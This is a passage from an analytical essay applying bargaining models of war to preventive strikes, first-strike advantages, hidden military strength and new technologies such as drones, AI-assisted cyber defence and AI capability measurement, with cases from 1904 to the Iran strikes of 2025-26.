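War can break out before either state has the weapon. If a state fears that whichever side gets it first will attack to keep the other from catching up, waiting becomes less attractive. Bas and Coe give the Six-Day War of June 1967 as an example. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but neither had a weapon it could deliver. According to some historians, Israel thought Egyptian troop movements in Sinai were the prelude to an attack on its reactor at Dimona, and struck first. Other historians dispute this account,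 and Bas and Coe don't try to settle the matter.

Wars to stop a rival's weapons programme are probably rare when nobody knows what the next important technology will be. Most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly, so governments have little reason to fight over an unknown one. The risk is greater when both sides can see which technology is coming and how much it will matter.

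### When deterrence costs more than war

A state may also attack a rival that it does not expect to grow stronger, because deterring it forever would cost more than a war. Powell gives a general condition for very patient states. At least one of them prefers war when

d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)(p_A − p_B)

where m_A and m_B are what the two states spend on their forces each year. A wins with probability p_A if it arms for an attack and strikes, and with probability p_B if B does so instead. If attacking gives neither side an advantage, the last term is zero and war is attractive when it destroys less than the two states spend on deterrence. In the earlier example of deterrence, the two states spend 0.12 together and war destroys 0.1. If the attacker would win 55% of the time, the last term adds 0.09, and total spending of just over 0.01 a year would be enough to make war attractive.

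Powell's example is a letter President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter it by staying ready to inflict, at a moment's notice, greater losses than the Soviet Union could. But he feared that the expense of staying ready, if it went on indefinitely, would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

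Eisenhower did not start that war, so the letter is weak evidence that the comparison causes wars, though it is good evidence that a president took it seriously. As the Soviet arsenal grew, a war would also have destroyed more, which made paying for deterrence look better. Powell's argument applies only to a war that removes the threat. If a bombing raid leaves the rival able to rebuild, the attacker still has to pay for deterrence afterwards.

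### Programmes that rivals left alone

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". Senior officials in his administration seriously considered a preventive attack, but the United States did not strike the Soviet programme, which produced a bomb in 1949.

Many historians explain this restraint by the military risks of a war. The United States had sent most of its troops home, it had too few bombs and aircraft to destroy the Soviet Union's many targets, and it did not know enough about the Soviet programme to hit it precisely. Soviet forces could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Others think American leaders held back because an unprovoked attack would have killed millions of civilians, and they did not expect the public to support it.

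Bas and Coe add that the United States thought it had more time, because American intelligence expected a Soviet test by about 1953 and considered one unlikely as early as 1951. The government therefore had no urgent reason to prepare for war. They point out that the American military build-up that began in 1950 took only two years, so the United States could have rebuilt its forces earlier if it had seen a need. They acknowledge that their model can't show whether cost alone would have prevented an attack. One would expect the same lack of preparation whether the government had ruled out war or was putting it off.

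The United States faced a similar choice over China. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Moscow about stopping the Chinese programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. State Department analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the risks of attacking. In the model's terms, American officials expected a small Δ, so they had little reason to attack even though they knew that China was close to a bomb.

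Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Governments seriously considered attacks several other times.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analysed attacks on nuclear programmes, and serious plans for such attacks, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them, and that states would accept serious consequences if the threat seemed great enough.

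On this evidence, most programmes survived because nobody felt threatened enough to attack them. British and French nuclear weapons, for example, did not alarm the United States as Soviet ones did. But the statistics may understate the effect of fear of retaliation. The rivals that seem most worth attacking are often the ones most able to hit back, so it is hard to separate the effect of feeling threatened from that of fearing retaliation. And if Debs and Monteiro are right, the threat of attack has its greatest effect on governments that never start a programme, and those governments do not appear in a list of attacks.

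### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

A state would lose less from a limited strike, such as a bombing raid on a reactor, than from a war, but the strike may only delay the weapons programme. In the running example, B would lose 0.27 of the pie a year if A got the weapon. A raid that delayed it by three years would save B about 0.8 of one year's pie, so B gains if its losses from the raid and any retaliation are smaller than that. At a δ of 0.95, B's losses from a full war would equal two years' pies. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack might need repeating, and that it could be more or less likely to succeed than a war. B also needs to consider A's response, because the raid may save B nothing if A starts again with more money and better hiding places.

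On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time, so Israel suffered little harm from the raid. Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Iraq still had no bomb by then, so Israel got at least some of what it wanted. It is harder to say whether the raid was the reason. Without it, Iraq might have got plutonium from the reactor, or it might have moved slowly while inspectors and French technicians watched. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to build one.

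The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is Debs and Monteiro's main example of an attack without conclusive evidence. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had not found an active nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and afterwards found that Iraq did not have one. The model explains how a rational government could make this mistake. Saddam had hidden a large programme before, so the inspectors' failure to find one did not prove that none existed. After the quick victory of 1991, American leaders could also expect to win easily.

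Saddam had a reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no forbidden weapons. Inspectors looking for such weapons would also learn where Iraq kept its ordinary ones, and his enemies could use that information in a war. His resistance still looked like guilt, because people expect an innocent state to want to prove its innocence.

The case does not fit the model perfectly. In the model, B knows how likely its searches are to miss a programme and draws the right conclusion from finding nothing, but American officials presented doubtful intelligence with much more confidence than it deserved. Some had also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. The model shows that honest uncertainty could have been enough for war, but not that it caused this one.

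### Iran since 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was largely visible before Israel and the United States bombed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had access to all of Iran's declared facilities. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the agency knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% purity, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons. This was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. But the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

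Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. The two governments justified the attack by saying that Iran had come too near to having the means to build a bomb.

This does not necessarily contradict Debs and Monteiro's prediction that no state will start a visible programme that invites an attack. Inspectors could see Iran's enriched uranium, but a decision to make weapons from it could have stayed secret. The speed of the last step made this more dangerous. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran could have turned its stockpile into material for nine or ten weapons within weeks, so inspectors might have had only that long to notice a change and raise the alarm. Iran may have thought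 it was safe as long as it stopped short of a weapon, while its enemies may have thought that waiting for proof would leave them too little time.

The strikes set the programme back, but they also made it harder to monitor. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but that Iran had not restored full inspections and still denied them access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. In the model, less inspection means that B learns less from finding nothing and has more reason to attack on suspicion. A strike that drives inspectors out can therefore make another strike more likely.

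The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were negotiating over the nuclear programme, American and Israeli forces launched a much larger attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. The US Department of Defense estimated that US military spending on the war had reached $48.3 billion by November. The American government's stated reasons for the attack included regime change as well as stopping an Iranian bomb, so the preventive motive explains only part of the attack.

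In August, Ynet reported that officials and nuclear experts thought the second campaign had significantly slowed the programme but, like the first, had not eliminated it. Experts believed that most of the enriched uranium had survived, much of it in tunnels near Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Iran could move these without large vehicles if it could reach them. By June the IAEA had no information about the stockpile, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that in November the agency did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material.

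The strikes damaged Iran's plants and made it harder for the country to produce a weapon quickly, though nobody outside Iran can say how long the delay will last. But Iran now has more reason to want a weapon, and outsiders are less likely to detect an attempt to build one.

The attacks have also created a commitment problem in the other direction, because Iran has to worry that if it gives up what remains of its programme, the United States and Israel will attack again once it is weaker. In November its foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that Iran wanted an agreement that would rule out further war, and guarantees that Washington was serious before talks went further. Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that President Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told Reuters that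 Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Iran could start on such a cut at once, but it would then have to rely for years on an American promise not to attack.

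## Weapons that reward striking first

A peace deal can fail even between two states that are evenly matched and expect to stay that way. If whoever attacks first is more likely to win, the two states may be unable to trust each other, and this drives preemptive war.

The two gunslingers, each tempted to shoot the other in the back, are in this position. The prospect of future dealings often keeps people honest, but Fearon points out that it can't protect the gunslingers, however long they expect to share a town, because the victim may not be alive to punish the shooter.

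### How large the advantage must be

Suppose A wins a war with probability p + f if it attacks, and with probability p − f if B attacks it. The advantage of striking first is the difference, 2f. As before, war destroys a fraction d of the pie.

A will leave B alone only if A's share of the pie is at least (p + f)(1 − d), which is what it could expect from attacking. B would win with probability 1 − p + f if it attacked, so it needs at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these demands come to (1 + 2f)(1 − d). If that is more than 1, no split satisfies both states, which gives Powell's condition for very patient states:

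2f(1 − d) > d

The first-strike advantage, 2f, therefore has to exceed the cost threshold, d/(1 − d), just as a power shift does. For evenly matched states and a war that destroys a tenth of the pie, the threshold is again about 0.11:

| Attacker's chance of winning | Least that each state will accept | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.450–0.550 |
| 52% | 0.468 | 0.468–0.532 |
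| 54% | 0.486 | 0.486–0.514 |
| 55% | 0.495 | 0.495–0.505 |
| 56% | 0.504 | None |
| 60% | 0.540 | None |

A fairly small first-strike advantage is enough to give states a reason to start a war when war would destroy little of what they are fighting over. If war destroyed 30% of it, the attacker would have to win more than 71% of the time, and if war destroyed half, no first-strike advantage would be large enough.

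Even in the last row, both states would prefer an equal split to a war they started at the same moment, which would be worth 0.45 to each. But either could expect 0.54 by attacking while the other kept the peace. They can't both go first, so a deal that both prefer to war always exists, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

Powell shows that this is closely related to the problem behind preventive war. In the last row, A has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks today. If it makes an offer instead, B can reject the offer and attack, which cuts A's chance to 40%. By negotiating, A shifts power towards B by 20 percentage points, although neither state has gained or lost any weapons. The shift takes only as long as B needs to respond. The assumption that states are very patient is therefore easier to accept here than for slow shifts, because few governments care much less about next week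 than about today.

*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) lists three things that determine how much a state gains by moving first: how secretly it can mobilise or attack, how much moving first would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If a rival would see the preparations in time to match them, the advantage disappears.

Some writers instead describe preemption as a situation in which neither state wants to attack, but each would if it expected the other to. Fearon doubts that two governments would often fight for this reason, because they want the same outcome and could talk. Talking doesn't solve the gunslingers' problem, since each is tempted to shoot even when he is sure the other won't.

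### Three meanings of "offensive advantage"

Only better odds for the attacker create the gunslingers' problem, but people also use "offensive advantage" for two other effects of technology.

One is a reduction in what an attacker loses by going to war. Before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV argued that sending his army into Spanish lands would be more convenient than continuing to feed it at his subjects' expense. Suppose an attacker would lose only a twentieth of its winnings to the damage of war, but attacking did not improve its odds. Attacking would then be worth 0.475 to each of two evenly matched states, so any share for A between 0.475 and 0.525 would keep the peace. This range is half as wide as before, but it disappears only if an attacker would lose nothing.

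Offensive advantage can also mean a higher chance of total victory or total defeat. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) gives an example that leaves out the costs of fighting. A risk-averse state values territory in proportion to the square root of the amount it holds. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that splits the territory evenly are equally likely, the state values war as much as a guaranteed 32% of the territory. If a new technology rules out stalemate and makes victory and defeat equally likely, war is worth only a guaranteed 25%. Between two such states, the range of settlements that both would accept instead of war widens from 32–68% of the territory to 25–75%, so this kind of offensive advantage may discourage war.

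One technology can have several of these effects. Railways and better supply systems let armies reach an enemy's capital, which made war riskier for both sides, but they could also increase the reward for moving first. Fearon expects the two effects to work against each other, so it's hard to tell in advance which will be stronger.

An offensive advantage is also different from a lead in technology. A technology raises f only if it makes attacking more rewarding than defending when both sides use it well. In the 1930s, Germany had worked out how to use tanks and its opponents had not. In the model, this head start raised Germany's p, though people often say that tanks favoured the attacker in that period. In Cold War Europe, where both sides had thousands of tanks, analysts thought that defenders had the advantage.

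### The cult of the offensive in 1914

By 1914, repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large advantage. Van Evera argues that Europeans came to believe that attackers had the advantage, and that this belief was a principal cause of the First World War. Every European power adopted an attacking doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that machine guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attacking 1,000 would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders if everyone fired once a minute, and 10,000 more if everyone fired ten times. Foch left out that the attackers would be crossing open ground while the defenders fired from trenches.

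According to Van Evera, such beliefs made governments want to mobilise first as well as attack first. He counts the Russian mobilisations of 1914 as preemptive, and says Germany apparently attacked the Belgian city of Liège before Belgium could prepare to defend it. The same beliefs also made slower changes in the ratio of forces more alarming, because a small change seemed likely to decide who could conquer whom.

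Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages did so much to cause the First World War. Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and he notes that no major war broke out in Europe for 24 years after 1890, when faith in the offensive was at its height. The leaders began to worry about the military advantage of moving first only late in the July crisis. Moving first also had a political disadvantage for Germany, which hoped that Britain would stay neutral if Russia looked like the aggressor. Fearon thinks that faith in the offensive mattered mainly because it narrowed the bargaining range, so that a few steps meant to show resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

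Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, cites newly available evidence that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. He argues that they provoked it to dominate the continent, not because they feared their enemies would move first. If he is right, the war that inspired much of the theory doesn't support it. Van Evera quotes the German chancellor predicting a "brief storm" and many generals praising the attack. But generals have reasons to sound confident in public, so their speeches are weaker evidence than what they told each other in private.

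### How often first-strike advantages lead to war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Lieber's account would remove the First World War from this list. Gleditsch reports that Reiter's later book, *Untied Hands*, finds essentially no cases of states escalating to war inadvertently.

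Preemptive wars are rare, but first-strike advantages can still be dangerous. Governments that see the danger can act to reduce it, for instance by forming alliances. First-strike advantages may also contribute to wars that have other main causes, as Fearon suspects they did in 1914, and a count of preemptive wars would not include those wars.

Fearon's 1997 paper tests the broader claim that wars are more common when attackers have the advantage. He treats long wars with few decisive battles as a sign that defenders had the advantage in a period, and short, decisive wars as a sign that attackers did. From 1648 to 1789, wars often consisted of one siege after another, and the median war involving a great power lasted four years. From 1815 to 1913, the median was under ten months. Yet great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period and four times in the later one, the opposite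 of what the claim implies.

His explanation is that decisive wars frightened rulers. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. After Napoleon, one or two lost battles could bring an enemy army into the capital. Between 1815 and 1975, 44% of the governments that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. Great powers also seem to have chosen their wars more carefully. They won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, and almost three quarters of those they started in the nineteenth century.

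Much else changed after Napoleon. For example, the diplomatic settlement of 1815 resolved many old disputes. Some of Fearon's evidence also supports the usual theory. Distance helps defenders, and 59 of the 67 wars he cited were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, which may explain the same pattern.

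A change that makes war more likely may also make it less harmful. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because cheap forces are enough to keep the peace. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be smaller and shorter. The states do worst in between, where they have to spend heavily to deter each other.

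Some scholars doubt that technology matters much. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examined railways, the rifle and artillery revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. It concluded that a technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but that leaders' beliefs about this have little effect on the likelihood of war. According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his 2005 book, *War and the Engineers*, Lieber found that armies could use greater mobility to defend as well as to attack, and could find ways round greater firepower. They fought, he argued, for the chance to gain influence over a rival.

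The reviewer finds much of this persuasive but objects that Lieber separates equipment from the way armies use it. Lieber assumes that powerful armies quickly learn the best way to use a new weapon, but other research shows that the German army reorganised and experimented throughout the interwar years. This objection matters more when technology changes fast. If a new weapon arrives before anyone has learned to use the last one, governments will have to guess whether the new one favours the attacker, and they may guess as badly as Foch did.

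### Drones

Small drones have made it much cheaper to destroy expensive equipment. According to *DroneShield-AI* (2026), Ukrainian operators have destroyed tanks with $500 commercial drones carrying improvised explosives, and existing defences may give soldiers only three to eight seconds to react. Defenders can benefit from this too, because tanks are an important means of attack and a soldier in a trench can fly a drone as easily as one advancing towards it. The tank losses therefore don't show that drones favour the attacker.

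By Fearon's measure, defenders seem to have the advantage in Ukraine, since the war was still going on four years after Russia invaded. NDU Press (2021) had already argued that defence was becoming dominant again on the battlefield, and warned that leaders who misjudge the balance often start wars they expect to be short. But one war isn't enough to separate the effect of drones from that of mines, artillery and foreign aid.

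The balance could also change suddenly. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated battles between two swarms of drones. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times its real size. This result comes from one simulated scenario, but it suggests that a modest improvement in range could decide whether a defence works. Two governments could easily disagree about whether the defenders' range was long enough.

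Most drones do not yet fight in large autonomous swarms. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that human pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine remotely. But Ukraine says it has drones that can finish a mission without a connection to the operator, and in March 2026 it opened its battlefield data to partners to train AI for more autonomous weapons.

### Cyberattack

A cyberattack often depends on a software flaw that the defender hasn't found, so surprise is valuable. A cyberattack could also help other forces. NDU Press points out that a temporary advantage in electronic warfare might disable air defences and allow a much more destructive air attack. If a cyberattack could do the same, it might raise f even though it destroyed little itself.

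AI that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain which side benefits more, and notes that defenders of critical systems adopt AI slowly because they have no standard way to check that it is reliable. Attackers can use it without such a check. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites researchers who expect AI agents to help attackers more, partly because agents can attack, with little effort, the many obscure systems that hackers used to ignore. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more hopeful. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it holds that AI can be good for security overall, but that defenders must adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do.

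A test of this began in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They also took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them.

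Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that they exploited the additional ones. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share mostly reflects the many extra flaws that defenders found. Mosk couldn't observe whether customers installed the fixes.

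This is good evidence that a powerful AI model can help defenders who get it first, but much weaker evidence about what happens when attackers have the same model. In a British government test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a company's network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was actively defending the network. Mosk also warns that restricting access makes software security unequal between countries. In the model, this inequality gives one side a lead, which changes p, but we can infer little about f from it.

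Records of exploited flaws also leave out flaws that a military has found and is saving for a war. Such a flaw becomes useless once the other side finds and fixes it. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster, a government with a secret way into its rival's air defences may have only a few months to use it.

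## New weapons and hidden information about strength

A government that has secretly found a flaw in its rival's air defences is stronger than the rival thinks. The rival will therefore offer too little in negotiations, and the government can't easily correct the mistake, because describing the flaw would let the rival fix it. Private information of this kind can cause a war even when the balance of power is steady and neither side would gain by striking first.

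### How much to offer a rival of unknown strength

Suppose state A is dissatisfied with its share of what the two states are dividing, and state B can make one offer to prevent a war. If B knew A's chance of winning, it would offer exactly what A could expect from fighting, and A would accept. If B doesn't know, it faces what Powell calls a risk-return trade-off. A is more likely to accept a larger offer, but that offer leaves B with less.

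Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B is between 0.4 and 0.6. A knows the exact figure, but B thinks every value in that range is equally likely. War would destroy a tenth of what the two states are dividing, and the winner would take the rest. To keep the peace, A therefore needs a share of at least 0.36 if its chance of winning is 0.4, and at least 0.54 if its chance is 0.6. A now holds less than 0.36, so it will fight if B offers too little.

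| B's offer to A | Chance that A accepts | B's share if A accepts | B's average result, including wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0% | 0.64 | 0.450 |
| 0.41 | 28% | 0.59 | 0.471 |
| 0.46 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.478 |
| 0.50 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.473 |
| 0.54 | 100% | 0.46 | 0.460 |

B does best by offering A 0.46 of the pie, although this leads to war 44% of the time. B's average gain over making the offer that A would always accept is less than 0.02 of the pie.

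To see why B stops at 0.46, let W be the width of the range (here 0.2), and suppose B's offer already satisfies A if A's chance of winning is no more than s above the bottom of the range. B could raise the offer to satisfy a slightly stronger A as well. If A turns out to have exactly that extra strength, B avoids a war and saves d. But if A is weaker, which has a probability of s/W, B pays more for a peace it would have had anyway. For each extra unit of p that the offer covers, the expected saving is d/W and the expected extra payment is (1 − d)s/W. These balance when s = d/(1 − d), which is the cost threshold again. The risk of war is the chance that A is stronger than that:

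1 − d/(W(1 − d))

or zero if this is negative. When d is 0.1, there is no risk if W is 0.1, a 44% risk if W is 0.2, and a 72% risk if W is 0.4.

Uncertainty therefore has to exceed the same threshold as a power shift or a first-strike advantage before war is possible, but exceeding it doesn't make war certain. The risk depends on the expected destruction as well as the uncertainty. If war would destroy only 5% of the pie, the risk at a W of 0.2 rises to 74%. If it would destroy 30%, there is no risk until W passes 0.43.

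These percentages are probably too high for most disputes, because real diplomats can usually make more than one offer and some dissatisfied states would still rather keep what they have than fight. Fearon shows that hidden information can also cause war even between states that agree on p, if one of them doesn't know how much the other minds the costs of fighting. In a common account of the Korean War, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South, and the United States then misjudged Chinese willingness to defend the North.

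### Why a strong state may stay silent

B can't learn A's strength by asking, because A would get the best offer by answering "0.6" whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, announcements a state can make without sacrificing anything do not change the risk of war.

A weak A gains from B's ignorance. If its chance of winning is 0.4, B would offer it 0.36 if it knew the truth and offers 0.46 because it doesn't. One might expect a strong A to want the truth known, but if its chance is 0.6 it can get 0.54 by fighting, and a fully informed B would offer 0.54 and no more. Suppose A could convince B only by showing how its new weapon works, and B could then use what it learned to cut A's chance to 0.55. A would end up with about 0.50. It does better to say nothing, receive an offer that is too low, and fight. (This depends on B making the offers. If A received some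 of what peace saves, it would have more reason to speak.)

To convince B, A has to do something that a weaker state would be unwilling or unable to do. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, forming alliances and making public threats that would embarrass the leader at home if they proved empty. Mobilisation is convincing partly because it might start a war. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek out a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. That motive would be strongest for a state whose main weapon nobody has seen in use.

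Governments also hide their intentions so that they won't be blamed for war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany was backing Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

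### Japan and Russia in 1904

Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two governments' estimates of their own chances added up to 140%. When the total exceeds 100%, a settlement can look better than war to both sides only if they expect war to destroy enough of what is at stake. In this case, they would have had to expect it to destroy at least 29%.

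Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria during 1903. The Tsar and his advisers were not eager to fight, since they thought an Asian war would waste resources they needed elsewhere. But they made no real concessions, because they believed Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

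Japan based its estimate on information that Russia didn't have. Its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its generals knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few foreigners had seen fight. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this. Explaining the war plan might have convinced the Russians, but it would also have helped them defeat the plan.

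Fearon presents the case as an illustration, and concedes that nobody had yet fully worked out the theory of how hiding military strength leads to war. Japan also had another reason to attack at once, because it expected a first-strike advantage. Russia's error may also have come partly from contempt, which better information would not have changed. Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a much more accurate view of the Japanese army.

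### When states show their weapons

States sometimes reveal secret weapons. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state in a long peacetime competition weighs the political gain from revealing a capability against the loss of its effectiveness in war. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that its rival may be unable to counter, or one that it could duplicate if the rival did counter it.

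The main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recounts how early Soviet missile submarines had to sail fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Later missiles could reach much further, and the submarines patrolled closer to home, partly because Western methods of finding them had improved. Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them there. A rival that learns it is vulnerable may thus remove the vulnerability, which is what a state fears when it keeps its methods secret.

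Holmes suggests a middle course in which a state shows what a weapon can do but hides how it works. He also points out that under total secrecy, crews may use a weapon badly because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions. Visible weapons can still mislead observers. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships carried superior missiles inside the hull.

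Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists three further reasons a state may disclose a new weapon in a crisis: to avoid having to take direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Because the state may be making up for weakness, a rival can't safely treat a dramatic unveiling as proof of overall strength.

### Theories of quick victory

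Rivals may not know what a secret new weapon can do, and its owner may not know either. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor has a theory of how to win quickly and fairly easily, often based on new technology it thinks it has mastered first. In 1941, after defeating France, Hitler sent troops deep into Russia without winter coats. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 some hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". The essay warns that AI could encourage similar hopes, such as killing or cutting off a rival's leaders at the start of a war.

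These failures were picked out afterwards, and they leave out new weapons that tempted nobody into war. The essay acknowledges that quick victories do happen. Still, the bargaining model gives a reason to take the warning seriously. A government that expects an easy war expects a low d, so a smaller amount of uncertainty about its rival is enough to make it risk a low offer.

### What outsiders can see of AI

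Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is much harder for intelligence agencies to count than missiles and warships, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore both expect to win. Besides misjudging its rival's strength, a government might overestimate its own if it entered a confrontation without knowing that the rival had already broken into its computers.

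Some of a country's AI strength is visible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that large data centres need a great deal of construction and electricity, and that few firms can make the most advanced chips. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a country has. It is harder for them to tell what a data centre's chips are used for or who controls it, since one country may run a facility in another. They also can't see the algorithms, which determine how much a laboratory gets out of its chips.

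The size of a rival's data centres is a poor guide to its strength in AI, because algorithms also matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were a year ahead could match one with six times as much computing power. If an analyst didn't know whether a rival's methods were a year ahead or a year behind, estimates of the rival's effective computing power would span a factor of 36.

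Even the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of about threefold a year with its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold. The earlier estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, whereas MIRI's covers newer models and includes later stages, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. Data centres still reveal something about a state's strength, because it needs chips to run its models, however efficiently it trained them.

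A government with full access to an AI model may still misjudge what it can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated hacking task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that such models process. A tester who stopped earlier would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. In such cases the owner doesn't know its own strength, so even an honest disclosure would mislead a rival.

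AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what their systems can do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in its AI system and can publish proof of it so that others can defend themselves. A competitor that sees the proof will infer that the laboratory has probably made progress, and may speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so in this analysis advanced laboratories publish such warnings less often than others do. A government that treated the published warnings as a representative sample would therefore underestimate the leading laboratories' progress.

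When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a summary of the model's performance but withheld details of unfixed software flaws. This resembles the middle course that Holmes recommends to navies. Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed the plans of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. In another case, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Governments might react to rumours just as quickly.

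### Would faster progress be safer?

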